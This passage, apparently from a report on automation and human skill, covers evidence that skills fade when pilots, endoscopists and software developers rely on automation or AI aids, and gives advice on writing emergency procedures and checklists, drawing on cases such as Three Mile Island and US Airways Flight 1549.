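The pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they use the time that automation frees to follow the flight, and lose them if they think about something else. But people who have trouble concentrating might let their minds wander more and make more errors without having lost any skill. The study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

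A more basic limitation is that the experiment measured only what these pilots could do in 2014. It can't show how much skill they had lost, because nobody had tested them years earlier and it had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. Together with the four-month experiment from 1971, it still gives employers good reason to worry more about diagnosis than about handling.

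Knowledge of the automation itself can also fade. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the FAA, compared eight pilots who met the American rule on recent experience with eight who had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier. Knowledge of how the flight management and autopilot systems work together seemed to fade more than knowledge of basic flight controls and engines. Collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed more vulnerable than planning and communicating. These conclusions are tentative because each group included only four pilots per aircraft type and the researchers relied largely on coding what the pilots said.

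Half of the 24 pilots had trouble programming or verifying a holding pattern, a loop that an aircraft flies while it waits, regardless of how long they had been away. Some of what looks like skill fade may therefore come from a gap that was always there, or from a skill that pilots rarely use even when they fly every week. Employers also cannot rely on people to report such gaps. Lubold and colleagues found that pilots were sometimes wrong about what they had done, and Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which pilots rated their own flying higher than their simulator results justified.

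### Checking without the aid

The best-known evidence on unaided checking comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths at the end of 2021. The Hospitalist reports that the centres then randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the system was introduced.

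Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The centres assigned patients at random, so doctors could not have made the other examinations look worse by reserving the AI for difficult cases. But nobody randomised which centres adopted AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, which the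 study could not rule out because it counted only the growths that doctors found.

Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have become used to help and searched less thoroughly without it, rather than lost any skill. They were experienced, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. If they were less thorough, a hospital may need only to set a minimum inspection time or give them feedback on their detection rates, but lost skill would require practice. To separate the two, researchers could ask the doctors to search recorded examinations with known growths as carefully as they can, then repeat the test after months of working with AI.

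A better trial would introduce the aid to teams in random order, as Gan and Gan propose. Researchers could then compare how well teams that had the aid and teams still waiting for it performed without it in the same month.

### Skills that people never acquire

Experienced doctors and pilots learned their work before the automation arrived, but Bainbridge worried about the generation after them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a small version of this problem with 52 software developers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution, and the others worked without it. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts, on reading code and on finding errors in it, which are the skills a person needs to check AI-written code.

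The developers with AI scored 17% lower, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. They were not significantly faster, averaging about 23 minutes compared with 25 for those without AI, according to The Decoder. Some spent a large part of their time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

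How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or had it write code and then made sure they understood the result, averaged between 65% and 86%, depending on the pattern of use. Those who left most of the writing or debugging to it averaged between 24% and 39%. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, and the stronger ones may have chosen to ask for explanations. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) adds that these groups are small and that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of the difference.

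AI can help people learn as well as hinder them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which students with access to AI did better on a later test. They gained about a quarter more from the learning session than the other students did, and some of that advantage remained a week later. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews such trials and finds effects in both directions. In one with about 1,000 school students, an AI tutor that gave answers lowered later exam scores by 17%, while the same model restricted to hints caused no detectable loss. An employer training new supervisors could therefore let them use an assistant that gives hints, and have them attempt each diagnosis before they see the machine's.

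Trainees' results with AI are a poor guide to whether they have learned. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a puzzle experiment in which participants systematically scored higher while using AI than they did after it was removed. Trainers need to test people without the aid.

### Rules on recent practice

Regulators in some industries set a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan compare two American rules. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, which is a little over a tenth of a full-time job. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming. To fly a type of aircraft, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days.

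Both rules count exposure to the job, which is easy to record but doesn't show what the person did during that time. An operator can complete seven quiet shifts without diagnosing a fault, and a pilot can make three landings without having navigated by hand or dealt with a false instrument reading. The nuclear rules partly make up for this by also requiring a yearly operating test and yearly practice at specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary. These are probably more useful for maintaining diagnostic skill than the shift count is.

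The landing minimum for pilots looks low even for maintaining hand skill. The long-haul captains in the German study averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days, about three times the American minimum, and a quarter of them still went outside the licensing limits.

The FAA has also encouraged practice without requiring a set amount. In 2013, after an increase in manual handling errors, it urged airlines to include hand-flying in normal operations and training. Gan and Gan report that a 2016 audit by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The agency was also poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, and therefore whether its advice had changed anything.

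In Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, an article in the aviation training press, pilots say that many airlines discourage or forbid hand-flying on normal flights. They also fear that flight-data monitoring will pick up small deviations and make them look bad. An airline that wants its pilots to practise has to accept small errors during practice as normal. It should also record what they practised, because hand-flying while following a flight director does little for instrument scanning, according to Casner and colleagues.

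None of these studies establishes how much practice is enough, because they mostly compare people who practise a lot with people who practise little and do not test several amounts. Until studies do, an employer can start with a modest amount of unaided work, test people regularly and increase the amount if their scores fall. Thinking skills may be fairly cheap to maintain, because Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that simple computer-based simulators can help.

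### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

An organisation may cut back on practice for good reasons. Gan and Gan show this with a mathematical model of an organisation that uses people and an automatic checker to find errors. All the model's figures below are calculated from inputs they chose for illustration, not from data.

The model uses d′, the measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory. When sources of evidence are independent, their contributions to the square of d′ add up:

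d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline is what people can detect without special training. When the checker fails, it detects nothing, and the organisation has only this baseline and its people's trained skill. That skill fades by 15% per period unless the organisation pays for training or sets aside routine work as practice. The organisation chooses the amount of training and practice that minimises the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors.

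This table shows three organisations after a long time in which the checker has worked. They allow false alarms on 5% of sound cases:

| Model result | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's contribution to d′² | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Human skill's contribution to d′² | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
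| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

With a strong checker, d′² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so the organisation catches nearly everything. When that checker fails, d′² drops to 0.73. When a weak checker fails, d′² drops only from 7.62 to 5.37, because people were supplying most of the evidence.

The organisation with the strong checker stops paying for extra human skill even though it foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error. It does so because the checker already catches almost everything, so a little more skill would prevent very few errors. In a long simulation, it misses fewer errors overall than the organisation with the weak checker (8.8% against 15.0%), but more during interruptions (41.3% against 23.0%). It recovers most of the difference within ten periods because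 it starts rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much harm an error can do in the meantime.

A regulator or manager who cares about the worst moments can set a minimum skill level, such as being able to detect half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In the model, this minimum adds nothing to an organisation's costs if its checker is weak or medium, and about 15% if its checker is strong.

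The result depends on the assumption that human skill and the checker can replace each other. Some tools make expertise more valuable because someone has to interpret their output, so improving such a tool could give an organisation reason to train people more. The aviation and colonoscopy studies don't show which case is more common, because none of them measured how organisations changed their training when the automation improved.

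### How large a reserve has to be

Organisations sometimes plan to retrain people if the automation fails. Gan and Gan use a simple sum to show why this is not enough. Suppose the work requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that starts when the checker fails takes four periods to have any effect. The organisation must then get through the present period and the next three on the skill it already has. If it starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729. To have 1 left in the last of these periods, it must start at

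1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

or 37% above the requirement. From there its skill falls to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1. The 10% loss is another hypothetical figure, separate from the 15% in the table. The reserve grows quickly if training is slow: with a delay of eight periods, the starting level would have to be 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.09.

The extra 37% applies to the skill term in the formula, not to the number of staff or the share of errors they catch. An organisation that must detect half of all errors at the 5% false-alarm rate has to start at about 60%. If it starts at 50%, it will detect about 41% three periods later.

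The sum leaves out trainees who are about to qualify and any skill people regain by doing the checking themselves during the outage. Either would reduce the reserve the organisation needs. The organisation may need no reserve if it can safely stop the work until the checker is back, or if it has a second, independent checker.

To use this calculation, an employer needs to know how fast its own people lose skill, which is hard to measure. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Such a test can show that a team is far below its target, but it cannot detect a typical loss over a single period. The employer should therefore leave more time between tests or pool results across reviewers. It should not treat a small drop in one person's score as evidence of skill fade.

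## How to write procedures that supervisors can use

Supervisors depend more on written procedures when their diagnostic skill has faded. But older emergency procedures often helped only after someone had worked out what was wrong, as operators found at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

### Procedures that needed a diagnosis

Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened as it should on top of the pressurizer, the tank that controls coolant pressure. When the pressure fell again, the valve stuck open. A control room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the operators took the light to mean the valve was shut, and that coolant escaped for more than two hours.

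The water level also misled them. Steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing coolant. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted.

The plant had a separate emergency procedure for each kind of event, so operators had to identify the fault before they could find the right one. A crew that did not suspect a stuck valve had no reason to look up the procedure for it. That procedure also left out the most important point, that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve, a second valve on the same line. The President's Commission called the relevant procedures "at least very confusing" and thought operators could read them as calling for the wrong actions they took. A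 senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system, had written about a very similar accident beforehand, but no clear new instructions reached the operators.

### Symptom-based procedures

The writers of a symptom-based procedure, which works from instrument readings and not from a named fault, start from the few functions that must keep working if the reactor is to stay safe. They then choose readings that show whether each function is in trouble. Many American plants use a version by Westinghouse, another reactor supplier, which has six functions in a fixed order of priority:

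| Priority | Safety function | What the crew has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subcriticality | Has the nuclear chain reaction stopped? |
| 2 | Core cooling | Is the coolant keeping the fuel cool enough? |
| 3 | Heat sink | Can the steam generators carry the heat away? |
| 4 | Integrity | Is the reactor vessel cooling too fast for its pressure? |
| 5 | Containment | Is the building holding in pressure and radiation? |
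| 6 | Inventory | Is there the right amount of coolant? |

Each function has a status tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions about instrument readings that ends in a colour. Green means the function is satisfactory, and yellow, orange and red mean increasingly serious trouble. The core-cooling tree, for example, turns red if the coolant leaving the core is hotter than about 1,200°F. The crew then leaves its current procedure and starts the one for restoring core cooling. The crew deals with any red function before any orange one, and takes functions of the same colour in the order in the table. The pressurizer level, which misled the operators at Three Mile Island, belongs to the function with the lowest priority.

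The individual steps also allow for operators being wrong about the plant's condition. They are laid out in two columns. The left column gives an action and its expected response, and the right column gives instructions for when that response does not appear. One step has operators check that the relief valves are closed. If one is open when the pressure is low, they close it by hand, and if it will not close, they shut its block valve. A crew would reach this step even if they did not suspect a leak. Similarly, before operators cut back emergency cooling water, they have to confirm several readings, including how far the coolant is from boiling, rather than rely on a high pressurizer level alone.

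Responding to symptoms helps when the diagnosis is uncertain, because several faults often call for the same first actions, and the crew can protect the reactor while still working out what happened. But the crew still needs a diagnosis. If a tube bursts inside a steam generator, the crew has to isolate that generator and lower the pressure, and would be slow to do so if it treated one symptom at a time. The Westinghouse procedures therefore combine both approaches, guiding the crew through a diagnosis to a recovery procedure for the particular event while someone keeps checking the status trees in case the diagnosis is wrong.

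The approach also depends on working instruments and people who trust them. At Three Mile Island, technicians measured extremely high temperatures at the top of the core, but their supervisor dismissed the readings as unreliable. People who write procedures for other industries also need to know which functions matter and which readings show that one has been lost. A pipeline company could do this fairly easily. Its procedure could require controllers to stop the pumps whenever much more oil enters the line than leaves it, whether they suspect a leak or a pocket of vapour.

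American regulators moved towards this approach within a few years. The action plan after the accident also called for procedures covering smaller, more likely emergencies that earlier procedures had left out, according to *Guidelines for preparing emergency procedures for nuclear power plants*, a report from Pacific Northwest Laboratories. According to the NRC's *Task HF4*, the agency told every plant in December 1982 to submit a package describing how it would upgrade its emergency procedures, and began auditing the results in 1984. Westinghouse's *procedures development and maintenance*, a page on its website, dates the first revision of the company's emergency response guidelines to 1983.

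### NASA's seven steps

Few employers can copy the nuclear industry's procedures, but they can follow a method for writing their own. *Designing Flightdeck Procedures* (Barshi, Mauro and colleagues, 2016), a NASA report for people who write airline procedures, sets out seven steps based on the research literature, accident reports, cockpit observation and two decades of work with airlines. Most of its advice is therefore experienced judgement that has not been tested in its own trial.

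Step 1 is to decide whether anything has changed enough to need a new procedure. New equipment, new staff, a new kind of operation or a recurring problem can all be reasons to write one. Manufacturers supply procedures with their equipment, but these cover the machine's requirements, not the conditions in which a particular customer uses it.

Step 2 is to set up the work by finding people who know the technology, the operation and human factors, and giving them enough time. The group should include both captains and first officers, since both will use the procedures.

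In step 3, the team finds out what the problem is. Barshi and colleagues give the example of two incidents that look unrelated. One crew began its take-off with the flaps unset, and another drove down the wrong taxiway. Both crews had been doing their "before take-off" procedure while taxiing. An interruption made the first crew skip the flaps, and the second was busy with the procedure when it should have turned. Moving the procedure to a time when the aircraft is standing still deals with both problems. An airline might instead add a flap check and an extra call-out at each taxiway, but that would give crews even more to do while taxiing.

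The main tool for writing these procedures is a task analysis, in which the team lists each action in time order and notes what the equipment requires, what else is happening and where a person is likely to make a mistake. A version for two people puts the captain's actions on one side of the page and the first officer's on the other, so that conflicts are easy to see.

Step 4 is the design itself, which starts with deciding whether the task needs a procedure. Barshi and colleagues reserve procedures for tasks that have only one acceptable method, and leave people some discretion elsewhere. For instance, an aircraft on an instrument approach has to stay on the radio beams, but its crew can choose when to lower the landing gear, as long as everything is ready by a specified point. Too many procedures are hard to remember and cause resentment. They can also leave people unwilling to act on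 their own initiative when no procedure exists.

If the task needs a procedure, the team writes a prototype and looks for conflicts. It can remove a conflict by moving a step to another time, giving it to another person or changing it. Suppose the captain has to start the engines while talking to the ground crew. The airline can delay the engine start until the ground crew has left, give the job to the first officer or stop the conversation during the start. If none of these is possible, the team can add a check that catches the likely error, but this is a weaker remedy because the conflict remains.

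The team then tests the draft, starting with its own pilots talking it through and ending in a full simulator. The most useful test uses ordinary pilots who had no part in writing the procedure and have had only the training everyone else will get. If the writers can follow the procedure but these pilots can't, the writers are probably using a trick they never wrote down.

Writing the procedure is only step 5, after most of the decisions have been made. Step 6 is to introduce it. Pilots have spent years building their habits and may see no problem that needs solving, so Barshi and colleagues recommend that training explain why the procedure has changed. Step 7 is to check whether people use the procedure and whether it works, using observation, recorded data, reports and surveys.

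### Five things to state

Barshi and colleagues say every procedure should state five things: its purpose, when to carry it out, who does each step, how to do it and how to confirm that it worked. The last is easy to leave out. A step might read "Set hydraulic pump switch to ON before taxiing", because the aircraft needs hydraulic pressure to steer and brake. But the switch can be on while the pump has failed or the pressure is still building up, so the procedure needs another step that tells the pilot to read the pressure and what value to look for. Barshi and colleagues distinguish verifying that someone took an action from validating that it had the intended effect. Validation may be possible only some time later. The light at Three Mile Island allowed neither, because it did not show whether the valve had moved.

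A procedure can also state how far conditions may drift before the crew has to act. In an example from Barshi and colleagues, pilots approaching a runway aim for a reference speed. If they fall below it, they correct the speed, and if they fall more than 5 knots below it, they abandon the landing. The second limit is a trigger point. The airline sets it some way above the stall speed, because a limit set exactly where the danger begins would leave the crew no time to react.

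### From philosophy to practice

Supervisors also need guidance for situations that no procedure covers. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and destroyed all the hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's controls. The captain asked the flight engineer for the procedure, and the engineer said there was none. The crew improvised a way to control the aircraft and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, where well over half of the passengers survived. *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures* (Degani and Wiener, 1994) uses this case to argue that an organisation cannot write a procedure for everything.

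They recommend a chain they call the four Ps. Philosophy is management's general view of how to run the operation, and policies state how it expects people to work. Procedures apply those policies to particular tasks, and practices are what people do on the day. In one of their examples, an airline's philosophy is that automation is just another tool. Its policy leaves the use of automation to the crew, within reason. Its procedure for a certain kind of landing therefore starts with the crew choosing how much automation to use, and the remaining steps depend on that choice.

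When no procedure covers a situation, a supervisor can work back up the chain to the policy and then to the philosophy. Writers can also use this chain to find contradictions. Degani and Wiener describe an airline whose marketing department wanted captains at the cockpit door to say goodbye to first-class passengers. Nobody intended this as a safety decision, but it left the first officer alone to do most of the checklist for securing the aircraft, which both pilots would normally have done together.

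A control room's philosophy might be that a needless stop is always forgivable. Its policy would then let any controller stop the line without asking, and its procedure would give the limit at which they must stop it. Managers would still have to find out what controllers actually do on night shifts. At Enbridge, staff had come to accept overruns of the ten-minute limit, and a written philosophy would have made little difference unless someone had noticed that practice and dealt with it.

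### Writing the steps

The rules in this table follow the advice of Barshi and colleagues. The lines themselves are made up for an imaginary plant:

| Rule | Poor line | Better line |
|---|---|---|
| One action per step | Close V-12, start pump B and check the flow. | 4. Close V-12. 5. Start pump B. 6. Check that flow is 30–40 litres a minute. |
| Condition before action | Open the drain if pressure is below 2 bar. | IF pressure is below 2 bar, THEN open the drain. |
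| Warning before the step | 7. Open the vent. Warning: vent gas is toxic. | WARNING: Vent gas is toxic and can kill in minutes. 7. Put on breathing apparatus. 8. Open the vent. |
| Help people keep their place | Repeat the above for the other pumps. | ☐ 9. Start pump C. ☐ 10. Start pump D. Continues on next page. |
| Few cross-references | Isolate the pump as per OP-114. | 11. Close V-3. 12. Close V-4. |
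| One name for each thing | Shut the feed valve. Confirm that V-12 is closed. | Close V-12. Confirm that V-12 is closed. |
| Give the value | Set cooling flow as required. | Set cooling flow to 35 litres a minute. |

Most of these rules protect a reader who is hurried or interrupted. Someone who reads "Open the drain" may reach for the handle before reading the condition that follows. A warning should describe the hazard and its consequence but contain no action, because readers who skip warnings would miss the action. This is why the breathing apparatus has its own step in the example.

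Cross-references make people lose their place, and they become wrong when someone revises one document and not the other. An unavoidable cross-reference should give the procedure, step and page, and state whether to come back afterwards. Consistent wording matters in speech too. Barshi and colleagues mention a fatal misunderstanding in which "descend, two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet, was taken as "descend to four zero zero", meaning 400 feet.

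Checklists come in two kinds. A do-list contains every action, and the reader performs each one as she comes to it. With the other kind, the crew first does the work from memory, then uses the list to confirm selected items. Barshi and colleagues would select actions that would be dangerous to miss, and items that show that a whole series of actions went well. Normal engine readings, for instance, confirm the entire engine start. The crew's answers should describe what they see. A pilot can reply "set" to "flaps" without looking, but to reply "position fifteen, indicated fifteen" she has to look at both the lever and the gauge.

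A checklist also needs a reliable cue to start it, a quiet moment to do it in, and a spoken call when it is complete. The most important items should come early, so that they are more likely to be done before an interruption.

When someone misses an item in a procedure and an incident follows, managers often want to list the item twice. Barshi and colleagues doubt that this helps, because a person who believes she has done something will probably still believe it the second time. They prefer a different kind of check, such as having pilots briefly advance the throttles before take-off, which should set off a warning horn if the flaps are not set. This check has failed in the past, and it can't detect flaps set to the wrong position.

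### Writer's guides and alarm-response sheets

A plant may have hundreds of procedures by dozens of writers. A writer's guide fixes the layout, the approved verbs and the way to express conditions, so that the procedures all read alike. American nuclear plants had to send the NRC a package containing a writer's guide, technical guidelines for the plant, a plan for checking the procedures and a training programme. At least one plant had operating crews review drafts and try them in a simulator before finishing the text.

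In the United States, a federal rule on process safety covers the content of procedures at chemical plants and refineries more than their wording. Plants must write procedures for each phase of operation, including start-up, temporary operation and emergency shutdown, and certify every year that they are current. The procedures must give the operating limits, the consequences of exceeding them, and the steps to correct or avoid a deviation. A writer's guide can then specify a fixed place on the page for these limits and steps.

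The same information belongs on an alarm-response sheet. This illustration is for the chemical reactor in the training session described earlier, with an alarm added at the point where operators should speak up:

| Item | Cooling valve more than 50% open |
|---|---|
| Is it genuine? | Check that water flow has risen too. If it has not, suspect the valve-position sensor. |
| First action | Tell the second operator. Do not increase the feed. |
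| Likely causes | Water temperature rise is smaller than normal: deposits on the cooling surfaces. Temperature rise is normal: the reaction is running hot. Second thermometer is below 80°C: the controller's sensor is reading high. |
| Time left | About 20 minutes until the valve is 70% open, if it moves one point a minute. |
| Trigger point | IF the valve reaches 70%, THEN cut the feed, even if the cause is unknown. |
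| If nobody acts | The valve opens fully and the temperature rises out of control. |

Writing such a sheet also tests whether the alarm is needed. If nobody can name an action for the operator to take, the system should probably log the event without raising an alarm.

No sheet can help during a flood of alarms like the one at the Toledo refinery. If reading and following a sheet takes one minute, an operator can deal with at most 60 alarms an hour. A plant with more alarms than that has to remove or group them before the sheets are useful.

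### Matching the form to the tempo

The amount of time that people have should determine the form of the document. The times here are rough judgements:

| Time to act | Form | How to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Memory items | A few actions, each tied to a cue that people can practise recognising |
| Minutes | Short read-and-do list | The actions that limit the damage come first; no explanations |
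| Tens of minutes, cause uncertain | Decision chart | Little text beyond questions, readings and actions; no crossing lines |
| Hours | Reference text | Causes, background and options, with an index under every name a reader might look up |

Barshi and colleagues advise writers to avoid memory items whenever possible. People rarely perform emergency procedures outside training, so they are likely to forget steps or mix them up. When there is no time to read, the memorised action should ideally be right for most faults that produce the same cue, and do little harm otherwise. Writers should still print memory items at the top of the list, so somebody can confirm them once there is time to read.

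The checklist used on US Airways Flight 1549 was suited to a different emergency. On 15 January 2009, the Airbus A320 flew into a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport, and both engines lost nearly all their thrust. The first officer started the checklist for the failure of both engines. Its writers had assumed that the engines would fail above 20,000 feet, where a crew has time to glide and try repeatedly to restart them. The checklist was three pages long, and the crew had about three and a half minutes before the aircraft came down on the Hudson River.

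All 155 people on board survived, but the NTSB found that the crew had got through only about a third of the checklist. Much of that third was about restarting the engines, and the crew had no way of knowing that these were too badly damaged to restart. They never reached the steps for landing on water. One of those steps was to press a button that closes openings in the fuselage, although the NTSB thought water would have come in anyway because of damage from the impact. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, without waiting to reach that step in the checklist. The NTSB found that this helped because it kept the aircraft's electrical power and flight-control protections working.

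The NTSB recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. Such a checklist could begin with the generator, allow one restart attempt, and then go straight to the landing steps. The crew would need to choose between the two versions by altitude, which they can read at a glance, because they may never find out whether the engines can restart. To check any emergency procedure for this kind of problem, a writer can ask when the fault would leave the crew the least time, and mark how far down the page they would get.

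### A procedure rewritten

The following illustration is for a ship with an invented console and is not for use at sea. Station A controls the steering and both engines. A second person at Station B is about to take over the engines. Screens at both stations show who controls what, and a TAKE BACK button at Station A returns everything to that station. A poor draft might read:

> **Throttle transfer.** When required, thrust should be transferred to the lee helm. The receiving station is selected and control is accepted as appropriate, after ensuring that settings are matched. Steering should not be affected. If problems are experienced, refer to the Loss of Steering procedure. Caution: transfer should not be carried out in heavy traffic.

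This example is accurate, but it has most of the faults described above. It assigns no one a specific job. It uses both "throttle" and "thrust" for the same thing, and it switches from "Station B" to "the lee helm". The crew reads about matching the settings after it has accepted control, and about traffic after it has finished. "Steering should not be affected" states an expectation but gives the crew no way to check it. If something goes wrong, the crew has to find another document while the ship turns. That document would also be written for a steering failure, when steering may only have moved to the other station, as on the *John S. McCain*.

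The rewritten version begins with the conditions:

> **Transfer thrust from Station A to Station B**
>
> Purpose: To give Station B control of both engines while Station A keeps the steering.
>
> When: When the officer of the watch orders it.
>
> IF another vessel is within 2 nautical miles, THEN leave thrust at Station A and call the captain.
>
> WARNING: Selecting the wrong control moves the steering. The ship can leave its course within seconds.

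| Step | Who | Action | Expected indication | If it does not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer | Say "Transfer thrust to B. Steering stays at A." | A and B repeat the order | Repeat the order |
| 2 | A | Read out both thrust settings | B repeats both settings | Read them out again |
| 3 | B | Set both levers to those settings | B's levers match A's screen | Stop; thrust stays at A |
| 4 | B | Select THRUST | B's screen shows THRUST only | Press CANCEL; repeat step 4 |
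| 5 | B | Press REQUEST | A's screen shows "B requests THRUST" | A presses REJECT; go to step 4 |
| 6 | A | Press ACCEPT | Both screens show "STEERING A, THRUST B" | Take back |
| 7 | A | Turn the wheel 2 degrees right | Rudder follows within 3 seconds | Take back |
| 8 | A | Return the wheel | Rudder follows within 3 seconds | Take back |
| 9 | B | Slow both engines slightly | Both slow together | Take back |
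| 10 | B | Return both engines to the ordered speed | Both speed up together | Take back |
| 11 | Officer | Say "Steering A, thrust B. Transfer complete." | A and B each say what they control | Take back |

The way back is on the same page, and the crew learns it by heart:

> **Take back**
>
> IF the rudder does not follow the wheel within 3 seconds, OR anyone is unsure who has control, THEN say "Take back".
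>
> 1. A: Centre the wheel.
> 2. A: Press TAKE BACK.
> 3. B: Read out the screen. Expect "STEERING A, THRUST A".
> 4. A: Steer the ordered course.
> 5. IF the rudder still does not follow the wheel, THEN the officer warns nearby ships by radio. GO TO Loss of Steering, step 1, page 12.

The helmsman centres the wheel before pressing the button because he may have kept turning it while it had no effect. Without this step, the rudder would swing to wherever he had left the wheel as soon as he regained control. Analysing a prototype produces steps like this, which a writer might otherwise leave out. Step 3 of the transfer protects the engines in a similar way, because the levers at both stations match before control moves.

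Anyone can call "Take back", even without knowing what went wrong. A mistaken call only wastes a minute or two and means repeating the transfer, so people can call when they are unsure. The two-mile limit leaves time to respond. Two ships approaching each other at 18 knots close at 36 knots and cover two nautical miles in 200 seconds. Noticing the problem and taking back control might take 15 seconds of that. A real ship would need limits based on its own turning trials, and in a busy strait the two-mile condition might rule out the transfer for hours. The officer would then have to put the extra person in place before entering the strait.

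The new version is several times as long as the draft, which is acceptable for planned work. At ten seconds a step, the transfer takes just under two minutes. Before adopting the procedure, the ship's managers should test it with sailors from another ship who have had only the standard training and have never used this console. In some runs, the instructor should secretly transfer steering along with thrust, and record how long the crew takes to call "Take back" and whether the helmsman centres the wheel first.

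## How procedures perform in use

A simulator test shows whether people can follow a procedure, but not how they will carry it out after a few hundred repetitions in which nothing has gone wrong. Researchers have to watch people at work to find that out. They have done this most thoroughly on airliners, where the cockpit has a spare seat for an observer.

### Sixty airline flights

For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. He wrote down every deviation he saw from the written procedures, however small. He recorded 899 in all, an average of 15 per flight, and the number on a single flight ranged from 1 to 38.

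| Area | Departures | Most common forms | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists | 194 | Skipping the memorised actions and working straight from the list (48); answering without looking, or wrongly (43); leaving out or shortening an item (42) | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | Late or missing call-outs (211); missing cross-checks (113); not watching the aircraft's state or position (67) | 6% |
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | Wrong system settings (62); poor planning for contingencies (57); poor coordination between the pilots (56) | 35% |

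Crews made fifteen errors per flight, but Dismukes and Berman estimate that this was well under 1% of their opportunities for error. One airline's checklists alone contained 197 prompts and responses, and each could go wrong in several ways.

They were more troubled that crews corrected only 18% of the departures. That figure is hard to interpret because many departures could not be corrected afterwards. The most common of these involved the "1,000 feet to go" call, which the monitoring pilot makes shortly before the aircraft levels off. In 137 cases the pilot left it out or made it only after hearing an automatic chime. Crews did better with mistakes that could still be fixed, correcting 32 of the 62 wrong system settings. They corrected only one of the 113 missed cross-checks, which leave nothing on the panel to show that they were missed.

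In a closer look at 31 of the flights, 89% of departures from procedure had no effect except to weaken a safeguard. Another 44 departures, about 1.4 per flight, left the aircraft in a state the crew had to correct, such as a wrong speed or an incorrectly set system. Crews therefore needed their remaining safeguards fairly often.

Captains who were monitoring corrected 28% of the flying first officer's departures from procedure, while first officers who were monitoring corrected only 12% of the captain's. Berman could not tell whether first officers noticed fewer departures or kept quiet about them, although the United 173 crash suggests that silence was at least part of the reason.

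### Why a check fails

Someone who answers a checklist item without looking may be relying on his memory of setting the switch a minute ago. Dismukes and Berman point out that he can confuse this with his memory of setting it on an earlier flight. Even someone who looks at the switch may see the setting he expects instead of the actual one. In 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its cabin pressure control set to manual, probably left that way after maintenance. The crew missed this in their preflight procedure and again in two checklists. They lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed, and all 121 people on board died.

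Experience does not protect people from this kind of lapse. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) found 75 memory failures in a random sample of 1,299 incident reports, and attribute such failures to how normal memory works in familiar routines, not to a lack of skill. The presentation *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) covers 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a vital task and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

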